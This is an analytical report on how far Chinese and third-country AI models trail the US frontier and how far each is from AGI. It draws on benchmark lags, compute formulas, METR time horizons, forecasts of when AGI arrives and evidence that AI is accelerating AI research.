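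Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes another percentage gap between US and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the ChinaTechNews site, reported that it fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. By October it was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). If the figures come from benchmarks with a maximum score, some of the decline would have happened anyway as both countries' models approached that maximum, as in the invented benchmark example. A percentage also can't be converted into months without knowing how fast the leader's score was rising.

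### The newest models and estimates

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Interconnects' newsletter article *GLM-5.3* reports that the model beat K3 on many benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some, with about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as K3. Some independent evidence also supports its strength in coding. It ranked second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, which adds that this does not make it the stronger model overall.

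DeepSeek followed in September with V4.1 Flash, the model behind Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent figure. China Daily reports that it became the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Popularity there also depends on price, so it is weak evidence of capability. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says China trails by two to three months, and that it trailed by two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

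Two articles published a day apart in late November assessed China's position differently. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese developers that take turns leading.

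The backward-looking gap drops on the day a Chinese lab releases a model that beats all earlier Chinese ones, then grows by a day every day until another Chinese model does better. K3 was about five months behind on its release in July, and if no Chinese model had improved on it by early December, the gap would have been ten months. The number of developers directly affects the lag, because when several labs release strong models in turn, the gap has less time to grow between records. Journalists and analysts usually estimate the lag on release day, when it is at its lowest.

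Together, these estimates support a lag of roughly four to eight months in general capability in the second half of 2026. In everyday coding, the lag may be only a few weeks. The general-capability figures are already dated, since they rest on models from April to July and labs in both countries have released better ones since.

### What makes the lag look smaller or larger

The lag varies a great deal by skill, so a developer can make it look shorter by choosing which results to report. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3, 24 test vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 finds none on hacking or biology and no serious mathematics. British and American government institutes tested K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser.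 It never gained full control, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

Developers can also train their models toward public tests, either deliberately or by accident because the problems have spread across the internet. CAISI's results for V4 Pro seem to fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, they scored 44 and 60 percent.

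But the same table has evidence against blaming Chinese labs in particular. OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 percent on the public test and 41 percent on the private one, almost the same as V4 Pro. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. American labs also train toward public tests, and the practice distorts the measured lag only to the extent that Chinese labs do it more or benefit more from it.

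Distillation, in the strict sense, means training a model to reproduce the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to each possible next piece of text, which requires access to the stronger model itself. A looser version requires only an ordinary paid account. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains on its answers, or has it grade the weaker model's attempts. Anthropic has said several times that it traced campaigns of the looser kind to Chinese labs.

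Nobody outside the labs knows how much distillation has helped. According to scaling01, leading Chinese labs have improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American ones since about the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. But scaling01 does not consider this indirect sign good evidence, because a follower can see which directions worked for the leader, the index covers skills that are easy to train for, and the comparison includes only the two fastest Chinese labs.

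Interconnects argues that distillation is not the main reason Chinese labs keep up. The benchmarks on which GLM-5.3 beats its American rivals support this, since a model trained only on another model's answers rarely surpasses it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness in hacking. American models refuse many requests for attack software, and a developer can't train on answers those models never give. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), on GLM-5.3, suggests that any such weakness may not last.

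A distilled model's score still reflects its ability, as long as the model does equally well on new problems. Distillation mainly makes today's lag a misleading guide to the future lag, because part of the follower's progress depends on access that American companies can restrict.

Most lag estimates also leave out the cost of getting an answer, and including it could make a lag shorter or longer. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in price and ability, on problems that both could solve. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. At a fixed budget, V4 Pro could look better than its eight-month lag suggests. K3 could look worse, since scaling01 finds that it generally needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. It may also be larger than some of the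 models it beats, which would make it more expensive to run.

Nearly every estimate uses release dates, but a lab may have a model long before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. Fable 5, which has nearly the same ECI score, came out on June 9. Measuring from February increases scaling01's forward-looking gap from 11 months to more than 12.

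Chinese labs also need time between finishing a model and releasing it, so only the difference in waiting times biases the comparison. American labs test more thoroughly for safety, which scaling01 thinks could add about a month to the lag. In July, scaling01 also believed OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because of legal uncertainty over models with dangerous skills. A much stronger unreleased model would make the forward-looking gap longer than anyone outside the labs could calculate, but it would not change how long ago American models passed K3's level.

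### Why ten times the compute is worth only months

The formula in the previous section converts a tenfold compute gap into a lag of about 30 months, if American compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Chinese models trail American ones by only four to eight months.

Part of the explanation is that the tenfold gap is between countries, while Parrack's ratio for the leading labs is only about 3.5 to 1. Frontier labs' compute has also grown faster than the world's total. OpenAI's grew 17-fold in two years, or about 4.1-fold a year. At that growth rate and a ratio of 3.5, the formula gives a lag of about 11 months.

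The rest has to do with methods. Each year researchers find ways to get the same capability from less compute, and a follower can pick up many of them from published papers or from open-weight models that anyone can take apart. Suppose that better methods triple what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, an assumption chosen only for illustration. The leader's compute and methods together then improve by 4.1 × 3, or about 12-fold a year. If the follower has equally good methods and less compute, the formula becomes:

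lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in compute × yearly improvement in methods)

| What the calculation covers | Compute ratio | Yearly improvement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, compute only | 10 | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Leading labs, compute only | 3.5 | 4.1-fold | 11 months |
| Leading labs, compute and methods | 3.5 | 12-fold | 6 months |

The close match with the measured lag is partly luck, because the result depends on a ratio between labs that nobody knows well. If that ratio were tenfold, as Pilz and Khan project for the average of the top five, the last row would give 11 months. But a given compute gap clearly means a shorter lag when the whole field improves faster.

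A smaller lab can also put a larger share of its compute into the final training run, as MiniMax does. If a lab with OpenAI's share had ten times the research compute of a lab with MiniMax's share, its final run would use only about four times as much compute.

Training compute and capability can be only loosely connected. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its speculative estimate for GPT-5 is about 16 times as high. Yet K2 Thinking scored 145 on the ECI, compared with 150 for GPT-5, and American models had first reached 145 less than seven months before K2 Thinking's release. Grok 4, from xAI, may have taken more than 100 times as much compute as K2 Thinking, but it scored only 2 points higher.

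The lag would grow if Chinese labs lost access to the leaders' methods. In the last row of the table, a Chinese lab with the same chips but methods a year out of date would be about 11 months behind instead of 6. The Council on Foreign Relations says the gap may already be widening because American companies are using their own models to speed up work on the next ones.

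## Estimating how far each country is from general and superintelligent AI

A lag in months compares two countries with each other, but it leaves open how far either one is from AGI. No test measures that distance for a nation, so analysts have to build an estimate. They pick a definition of AGI, judge how close the best existing model comes to it, forecast when the leading country will get there, and add the time the follower will then need to catch up:

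follower's arrival = leader's arrival + follower's forward-looking gap at that date

On the right-hand side, the leader's arrival date is much more uncertain than the forward-looking gap. The gap is probably around a year or less now, while forecasts of the leader's arrival range from 2027 to 2040, partly because forecasters define AGI differently.

### Placing today's best models

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, was an early attempt at a scale. It grades a general AI system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms on most cognitive tasks. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everybody, which is the paper's definition of superintelligence. The level below "competent" is "emerging", which means about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat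 better, and the paper placed ChatGPT there. The paper doesn't specify a set of tasks, so two analysts can place the same model on different levels. The levels are also too broad to show a lag of a few months between American and Chinese models.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more exactly, as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists based on a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 counts as AGI.

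| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models' releases, or about a point a month. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029. But neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories, and a system that earns none there can't score above 90. A score of 90 could also be misleading, because a system that was perfect at everything else but couldn't retain new information couldn't learn a job the way a new employee does.

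The paper does not score any Chinese models. At a rate of one point a month, a lag of four to eight months would put the best Chinese model four to eight points behind, a small gap compared with the 43 points GPT-5 needed to reach 100. The test is designed to exclude physical skills and specialized professional knowledge, so even a score of 100 would not mean that AI could do most jobs.

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures instead how long a task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do most of the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes a human. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

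chance of success = σ(slope × log₂(time horizon ÷ task length))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a slope of 0.6 and a horizon of four hours, a model would complete 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 35 percent of eight-hour ones. Task length is the time people need, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

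METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

METR's results for Chinese models are older. It found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about as capable of working alone as the leading models of late 2024. As of May 2026, the last Chinese model it had added to its list was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. A country's current horizon can still be estimated roughly from its lag in months. If the leader's horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a country three months behind has a horizon of about 22 hours, and one six months behind has a horizon of about 13 hours.

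No specific time horizon marks AGI, so forecasters have to choose one. Suppose an AGI should be able to complete a task that takes a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. A 40-hour horizon would have to double 5.6 times to reach that length, which would take 20 months at the latest pace, until mid-2028. At the slower average pace that METR (2026) found since 2019, one doubling every 6.5 months, it would take until late 2029.

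The longest time horizons are also the least certain. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses this with longer tasks, but its full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure".

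Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Real work is often messier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

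Epoch AI found a similar shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, in which Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch's employees do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. A country can therefore have the best model on every index and still be some way from AI that could replace its office workers.

### Forecasting the leader's arrival

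Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, gives one of the earliest dates. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he considers minimal AGI more likely than not before 2028 and provisionally puts the probability at 65 percent. Legg uses the term for an AI agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

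Demis Hassabis, another founder of the company, defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Most people who can do ordinary cognitive work would fail that test. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) reports that he expects AGI within two to three years.

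In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

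Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in late November, Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation, but also gave a chance of about 20 percent that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

Legg and Hassabis are familiar with unreleased models, but they also work for a company that benefits if investors and customers believe AGI is near. None of the four forecasts is about a particular country, so applying them to the United States assumes that an American lab will still lead when AGI arrives.

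### Adding the follower's gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the newest measurement of the lag, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3. This lag is shorter than those measured in the summer, but it is backward-looking, and the formula needs a forward-looking one.

The trend lines that scaling01 fitted for Moonshot and Z.ai reach 161 points on the capabilities index in late December 2026 and rise by 13.8 and 16.2 points a year. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If these trends continue, the two Chinese labs would match that score in late April or early May 2027. By then GPT-6 Astra will be well behind the American frontier, since Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have already passed it.

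The table adds nine months to each forecast, which is roughly scaling01's forward-looking gap on the lab trends. This assumes that an American lab arrives first and that the gap stays the same.

| What counts as arrival | Forecast for the leader | Follower nine months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Typical human cognitive abilities (Legg) | More likely than not by the end of 2027 | By September 2028 |
| Full range of human cognitive abilities (Hassabis) | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Mid-2029 to mid-2030 |
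| Best human experts in every field (Patel) | By 2030 | By late 2030 |
| Full automation (Erdil's median) | 2040 | 2040 or 2041 |

Some of the spread comes from disagreement about the pace of progress. Patel made forecasts under two definitions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the definition. Changing the standard from the best AI researchers to the best experts in every field delays the date from about late 2028 to 2030, which is longer than the gap between the two countries.

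Using different definitions of AGI for different countries can therefore reverse their order. In the table, China reaches Legg's minimal AGI before the United States reaches AGI as Hassabis defines it, so an analyst who applied Legg's looser definition to China and Hassabis's stricter one to the United States would put China first.

If AGI is defined loosely enough, the distance to it is already zero. R. David Edelman of MIT said in a Brookings podcast in June that one could argue some form of AGI already exists, and that nobody should expect a clear moment when it arrives. If the best American models of June 2026 count as AGI, Chinese labs have probably reached it too, since their latest models are only about three months behind.

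### What happens to the gap if the leader speeds up

It is reasonable to assume a constant nine-month gap only if both countries keep improving at similar rates. Recursive self-improvement could make those rates diverge, because the country with the better models would also have better AI tools for research.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, and AI then triples the leader's pace for a year while the follower continues at the old pace. Measured at the old pace, the leader makes 36 months of progress that year and the follower makes 12, so the lead grows to 8 + 36 − 12 = 32 months.

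The backward-looking gap, which is the usual way of reporting the lag, would barely show this. For the first eight months, the follower is still reaching levels that the leader passed before it sped up, so the gap stays at eight months. By the end of the year, the follower has reached a level that the leader passed 1.3 months after speeding up, so the gap is 10.7 months. Journalists could truthfully report a lag of less than a year even though the follower was almost three years from the leader's current level.

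The result depends heavily on what the follower does, as the next table shows. In every row the leader starts eight months ahead, and both gaps are measured after a year. The forward-looking gap assumes the follower keeps its new pace.

| Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Backward-looking gap (months) | Forward-looking gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | Unchanged | 10.7 | 32 |
| Triple for nine months, then paused for three | Unchanged | 10.7 | 23 |
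| Triple | Double | 6.7 | 10 |
| Triple | Triple | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A country that is behind could speed up by copying the leader's methods and models, or by using its own models for research once they are as good as the ones that first sped up the leader's research. If it stole the leader's model weights, the gap in models would close immediately, but it would reopen if the country lacked the chips to use the stolen model for research.

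Compute also limits the leader, because even automated researchers need chips to test their ideas. If research labor and compute for experiments matter equally, a lab with a fixed number of chips needs nine times as much labor to do research three times as fast.

The leader may also choose to slow down for safety. In the table, a three-month pause reduces the forward-looking gap from 32 months to 23, which still leaves the follower much further behind than it started. After a slower year, the same pause would use up a larger share of the lead. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States can accept speed limits on its most advanced models only if tighter controls also slow China.

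### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

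Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

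The finding surprised some specialists, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's threshold for such a change is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

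The figure of 1.9 is sensitive to the method and models used, however. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz adds that the change of pace is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't verify part of the conclusion.

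Any claim that the pace of progress has doubled assumes that every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. If a point at the top of the index represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, some of the acceleration is an artifact of the scale. A backward-looking gap avoids this problem because it depends only on which model was better and when. The 32-month figure in the example is still affected, because measuring it in "old-pace progress" requires equal units.

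The acceleration may also be narrower than a general index suggests. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of capability, but these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models to improve. Both fields are very important to AI research, so faster progress in them could increase a country's lead even if models improved no faster at other work.

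Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says the lab reported no significant speed-up in October. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily, and its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

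Both statements could be true. Improvements get harder to find as a field advances, so a lab might need more help from AI just to keep its old pace. The lab also released new models between the two statements. The October account deserves more weight because it came with measurements, while the November one is an executive's explanation of the company's success.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster methods would have to improve for the pace of AI progress at Anthropic to double. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast. If methods normally contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times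 as fast.

Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast, which would require researchers to get four to nine times as much done. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. The estimate is very rough because it rests on several assumed proportions.

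Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound, and a simple extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a less extreme projection by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could come close to automating it by the end of that year. Either projection would put the leader's arrival years earlier than Erdil's median.

The effect on the gap between countries depends on how much Chinese labs gain from their own models. They should gain something, since Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at optimizing GPU kernels, according to scaling01. These are the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs. Better kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, which is especially valuable to a lab short of chips.

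Cotra's simple model gives a rough estimate of the possible difference. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive at the leading American lab and four times as productive at the leading Chinese one, and that the American lab has 3.5 times the compute, as Parrack estimates. The American lab would then do research about three times as fast (√(10 ÷ 4 × 3.5)). Without help from AI, its extra compute would make it 1.9 times as fast. Chinese labs have kept up despite a disadvantage of that size by learning from others' work, but it's unclear whether they could keep up with a lab three times as fast.

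### Whether AGI is the right finish line

Some China specialists object that these estimates measure progress toward something that isn't China's main goal. Kyle Chan of Brookings describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", because its leaders take AI very seriously but focus on using it throughout the economy. In testimony to Congress in April, Chan pointed to national programs that promote AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services.

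Cost is a large part of this strategy. Chinese labs have worked hard on models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and on storing parameters as shorter numbers, both of which make answers cheaper. Edelman says that some American companies privately admit to using Chinese open-weight models, despite misgivings, because the models cost about 5 percent as much as American ones and the work doesn't require AGI. Edelman argues that AI's power depends on how widely a country uses it, and that a model with perfect scores has little value if it stays in a lab.

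Robotics is China's clearest advantage. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* counts about 2.03 million factory robots in China in 2024, compared with 394,000 in the United States. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. A country with a weaker model but far more machines could get more physical work out of AI.

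These figures don't establish that China is ahead in overall AI use. Most factory robots repeat fixed movements and depend little on frontier models. Chan also acknowledges that American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the models that control robots, though they may find it harder to produce robots in large numbers. CSIS cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which the share of organizations using AI rose to nearly the same level in Greater China (56 percent) and North America (57 percent).

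China's priorities may also partly reflect its shortage of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes these priorities to both industry constraints and government policy. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A developer that can't afford the largest training runs has good reason to focus on cheap models and practical uses. If chips became plentiful, Chinese labs might put more effort into AGI.

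The main reply to the objection is that a country can lose its advantage in deployment if its rival gets much stronger AI, whether or not it was trying to build such AI itself. Automated researchers could make models cheaper and design better robots, and China hopes to compete in both areas. The strength of this reply depends on whether fully automated AI research would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually, a question Rhodium Group considers fundamental. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief, expects a gradual process in which factories, prices and customers would continue to matter. If Anthropic is right that the change could be decisive, a lead of several months at the start could matter more than China's two million robots.

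## Ranking the countries behind the United States and China

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that all countries other than the United States and China together account for about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022. The differences between these countries are small, so which one ranks third depends on what an analyst counts.

The ranking also depends on whether the European Union counts as one contender. BCG (2026), a consulting firm that advises companies on choosing between American and Chinese technology, counts it as one and calls it the strongest middle power. At the end of 2025, the EU had 12 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds, compared with 31 in China and more than 50 in the United States. The EU was also third in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of AI computing power, followed by Norway and Japan, according to The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. Norway probably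 ranks so high because data centers are built where hydropower is plentiful. But 27 governments share control of the EU's data centers, so the EU total is a poor guide to what any one government could do with a large amount of compute.

### Compute and models by country

A proper ranking would need to count both the AI chips on each country's territory and the AI chips its companies own. Ownership figures are harder to find. Epoch AI's ownership dataset groups Chinese buyers together but gives no totals for countries such as France or Japan, and it does not cover where the chips are located. The five largest American hyperscalers and all Chinese companies together own about 76 percent of the world's AI compute, and smaller American companies own part of the rest, so companies from all other countries combined must own less than a quarter.

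BCG measures installed compute by total data center capacity because it found no internationally comparable figures for AI chips. The table below also uses a proxy, the number of servers of all kinds, from *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG. The planned capacity figures come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario written in favor of a larger European buildout. The model counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. A dash marks a missing figure.

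| Country | Servers of all kinds (millions) | Planned AI data centers (gigawatts) | Notable models released in 2025 | A prominent domestic developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | – | 5 | – | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Saudi Arabia | – | 3.5 | – | Humain |
| UK | 2.7 | – | 1 | Google DeepMind, if it counts as British |
| France | 1.6 | about 8 | 1 | Mistral |
| Germany | 2.5 | about 2 | – | Aleph Alpha |
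| Japan | 2.2 | – | – | Rakuten |
| South Korea | – | 4 | 5 | LG |
| India | 2.0 | 5 | – | Sarvam AI |
| Canada | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1 | Cohere |

Among the countries behind the United States and China, the UK has the most servers, France has the most planned capacity and South Korea has the most notable models. None of the three measures is very good. Most servers contain no AI chips, and the UK has only 8 percent more servers than Germany. The United States has 33.4 million, 12 times as many as the UK.

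The planned figures slightly overstate France and Germany's position relative to the other countries. The French and German figures are shares of a European forecast that includes sites as small as 10 megawatts, while the others cover only announced projects of a gigawatt or more.

South Korea's third place in notable models is more certain, because two counts agree on it. Stanford HAI, which cites Epoch AI, counts 50 American, 30 Chinese and five South Korean notable models for 2025. Epoch AI selects these models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation. MUFG, which also cites Epoch AI, counts language models and finds the same order, with 104 American, 62 Chinese and nine South Korean.

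A count of models, however, gives a small model the same weight as a large one. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) counts any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, and training one can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5 is 660 times that threshold. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train notable models.

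### How far behind the best third-country model is

France's Mistral and South Korea's LG are two leading candidates for the developer of the best model built outside the United States and China. Calculating a model's lag in months requires its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI gives only to models with results on at least four benchmarks. BCG notes that the index did not yet include Mistral Large 3, a model from December 2025.

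An older model, Mistral Medium 3, does have a score. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* put it at 133 in early December 2026, which ranked 157th of 248 models. Mistral released it on May 7, 2025, and the method of neighboring models, used earlier for Kimi K3, gives its lag on that date:

1. Find the record-setting American models just below and just above 133. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, came out on June 20, 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, which Epoch AI puts at 136.6, followed on September 12, 2024.
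2. Count the months from each of those dates to May 7, 2025. The results are 10.5 and 7.8.

Mistral Medium 3 was therefore about eight to ten and a half months behind when it came out. A cruder method gives a similar lag of 12 months: the best American model at the time, OpenAI's o3, scored 147, or 14 points more, and the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The first method is better here because American models reached Medium 3's level before that trend began.

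The score is quite uncertain. An earlier version of the index gave Medium 3 a score of 134.9, with a confidence interval from 124.9 to 136.5. The lag is still about eight months at the top of that range, but it would be nearly 26 months at the bottom, where Medium 3 would be slightly weaker than the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

The best score on the index is now 173, but comparing Medium 3 with that would be unfair because Mistral has since released better models. Mistral Medium 3.5 solved 64.7 percent of a set of programming problems and Mistral Large 3 solved 35.3 percent, according to Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026). But Medium 3.5 ranked only 32nd of 46 models on Vals AI's overall index in May 2026, and tenth of the 18 open-weight models. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Mistral was probably behind several Chinese labs as well as the American ones, and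 its lag was probably longer than the four to eight months of the best Chinese models.

BCG estimates, based on the ECI, that Mistral's models have stayed about three to ten months behind the frontier. The three-month figure looks optimistic compared with the Vals AI ranking.

Mistral's newest large model is Mistral Large 4, which LM Market Cap's *Mistral AI* dates to October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page already includes it. If Mistral is still as far behind the United States as it was with Medium 3, Large 4 should match the best American models of December 2025 to February 2026, which score about 153 to 156 on the ECI. A lower score would mean Mistral has fallen further behind.

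South Korea may have overtaken France. In January 2026, LG's K-EXAONE came first among five teams in a government project to build a Korean model. It also ranked seventh in a global top ten in which every other model was American or Chinese, according to Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*. Without the scores behind that rank, we can't tell how many months K-EXAONE is behind the leading models. LG has since published K-EXAONE 2.0 on Hugging Face's *LG AI EXAONE* page. It has 750 billion parameters, about as many as China's GLM-5.3, but that doesn't mean it is as capable.

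A lag of eight to 12 months is a reasonable estimate for the best third-country model, though the only direct evidence is one French model from 2025. The true lag could be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of open-weight models seem to optimize more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### Whether Google DeepMind counts as British

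This ranking changes if Google DeepMind is counted as British. The company has its headquarters in London, but its owner is American and its researchers work in both Britain and the United States. Epoch AI has classified the lab in three ways. One table lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro model under the UK, another lists the lab's models under both countries, and a table from August 2026 lists them under the United States.

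If the Gemini models count as British, the UK had the world's highest-scoring model, Gemini 3 Pro, for about three weeks, from November 18, 2025, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The UK would also have been roughly level with China in mid-2026. In the August table, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scores 153.2, a difference well within the margin of error.

Counts of notable models also depend on how each source assigns models to countries. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where an author's institution is based, so one model can count several times. Our World in Data uses only the country of the main organization. Poleg divides a model's training compute equally among the countries involved.

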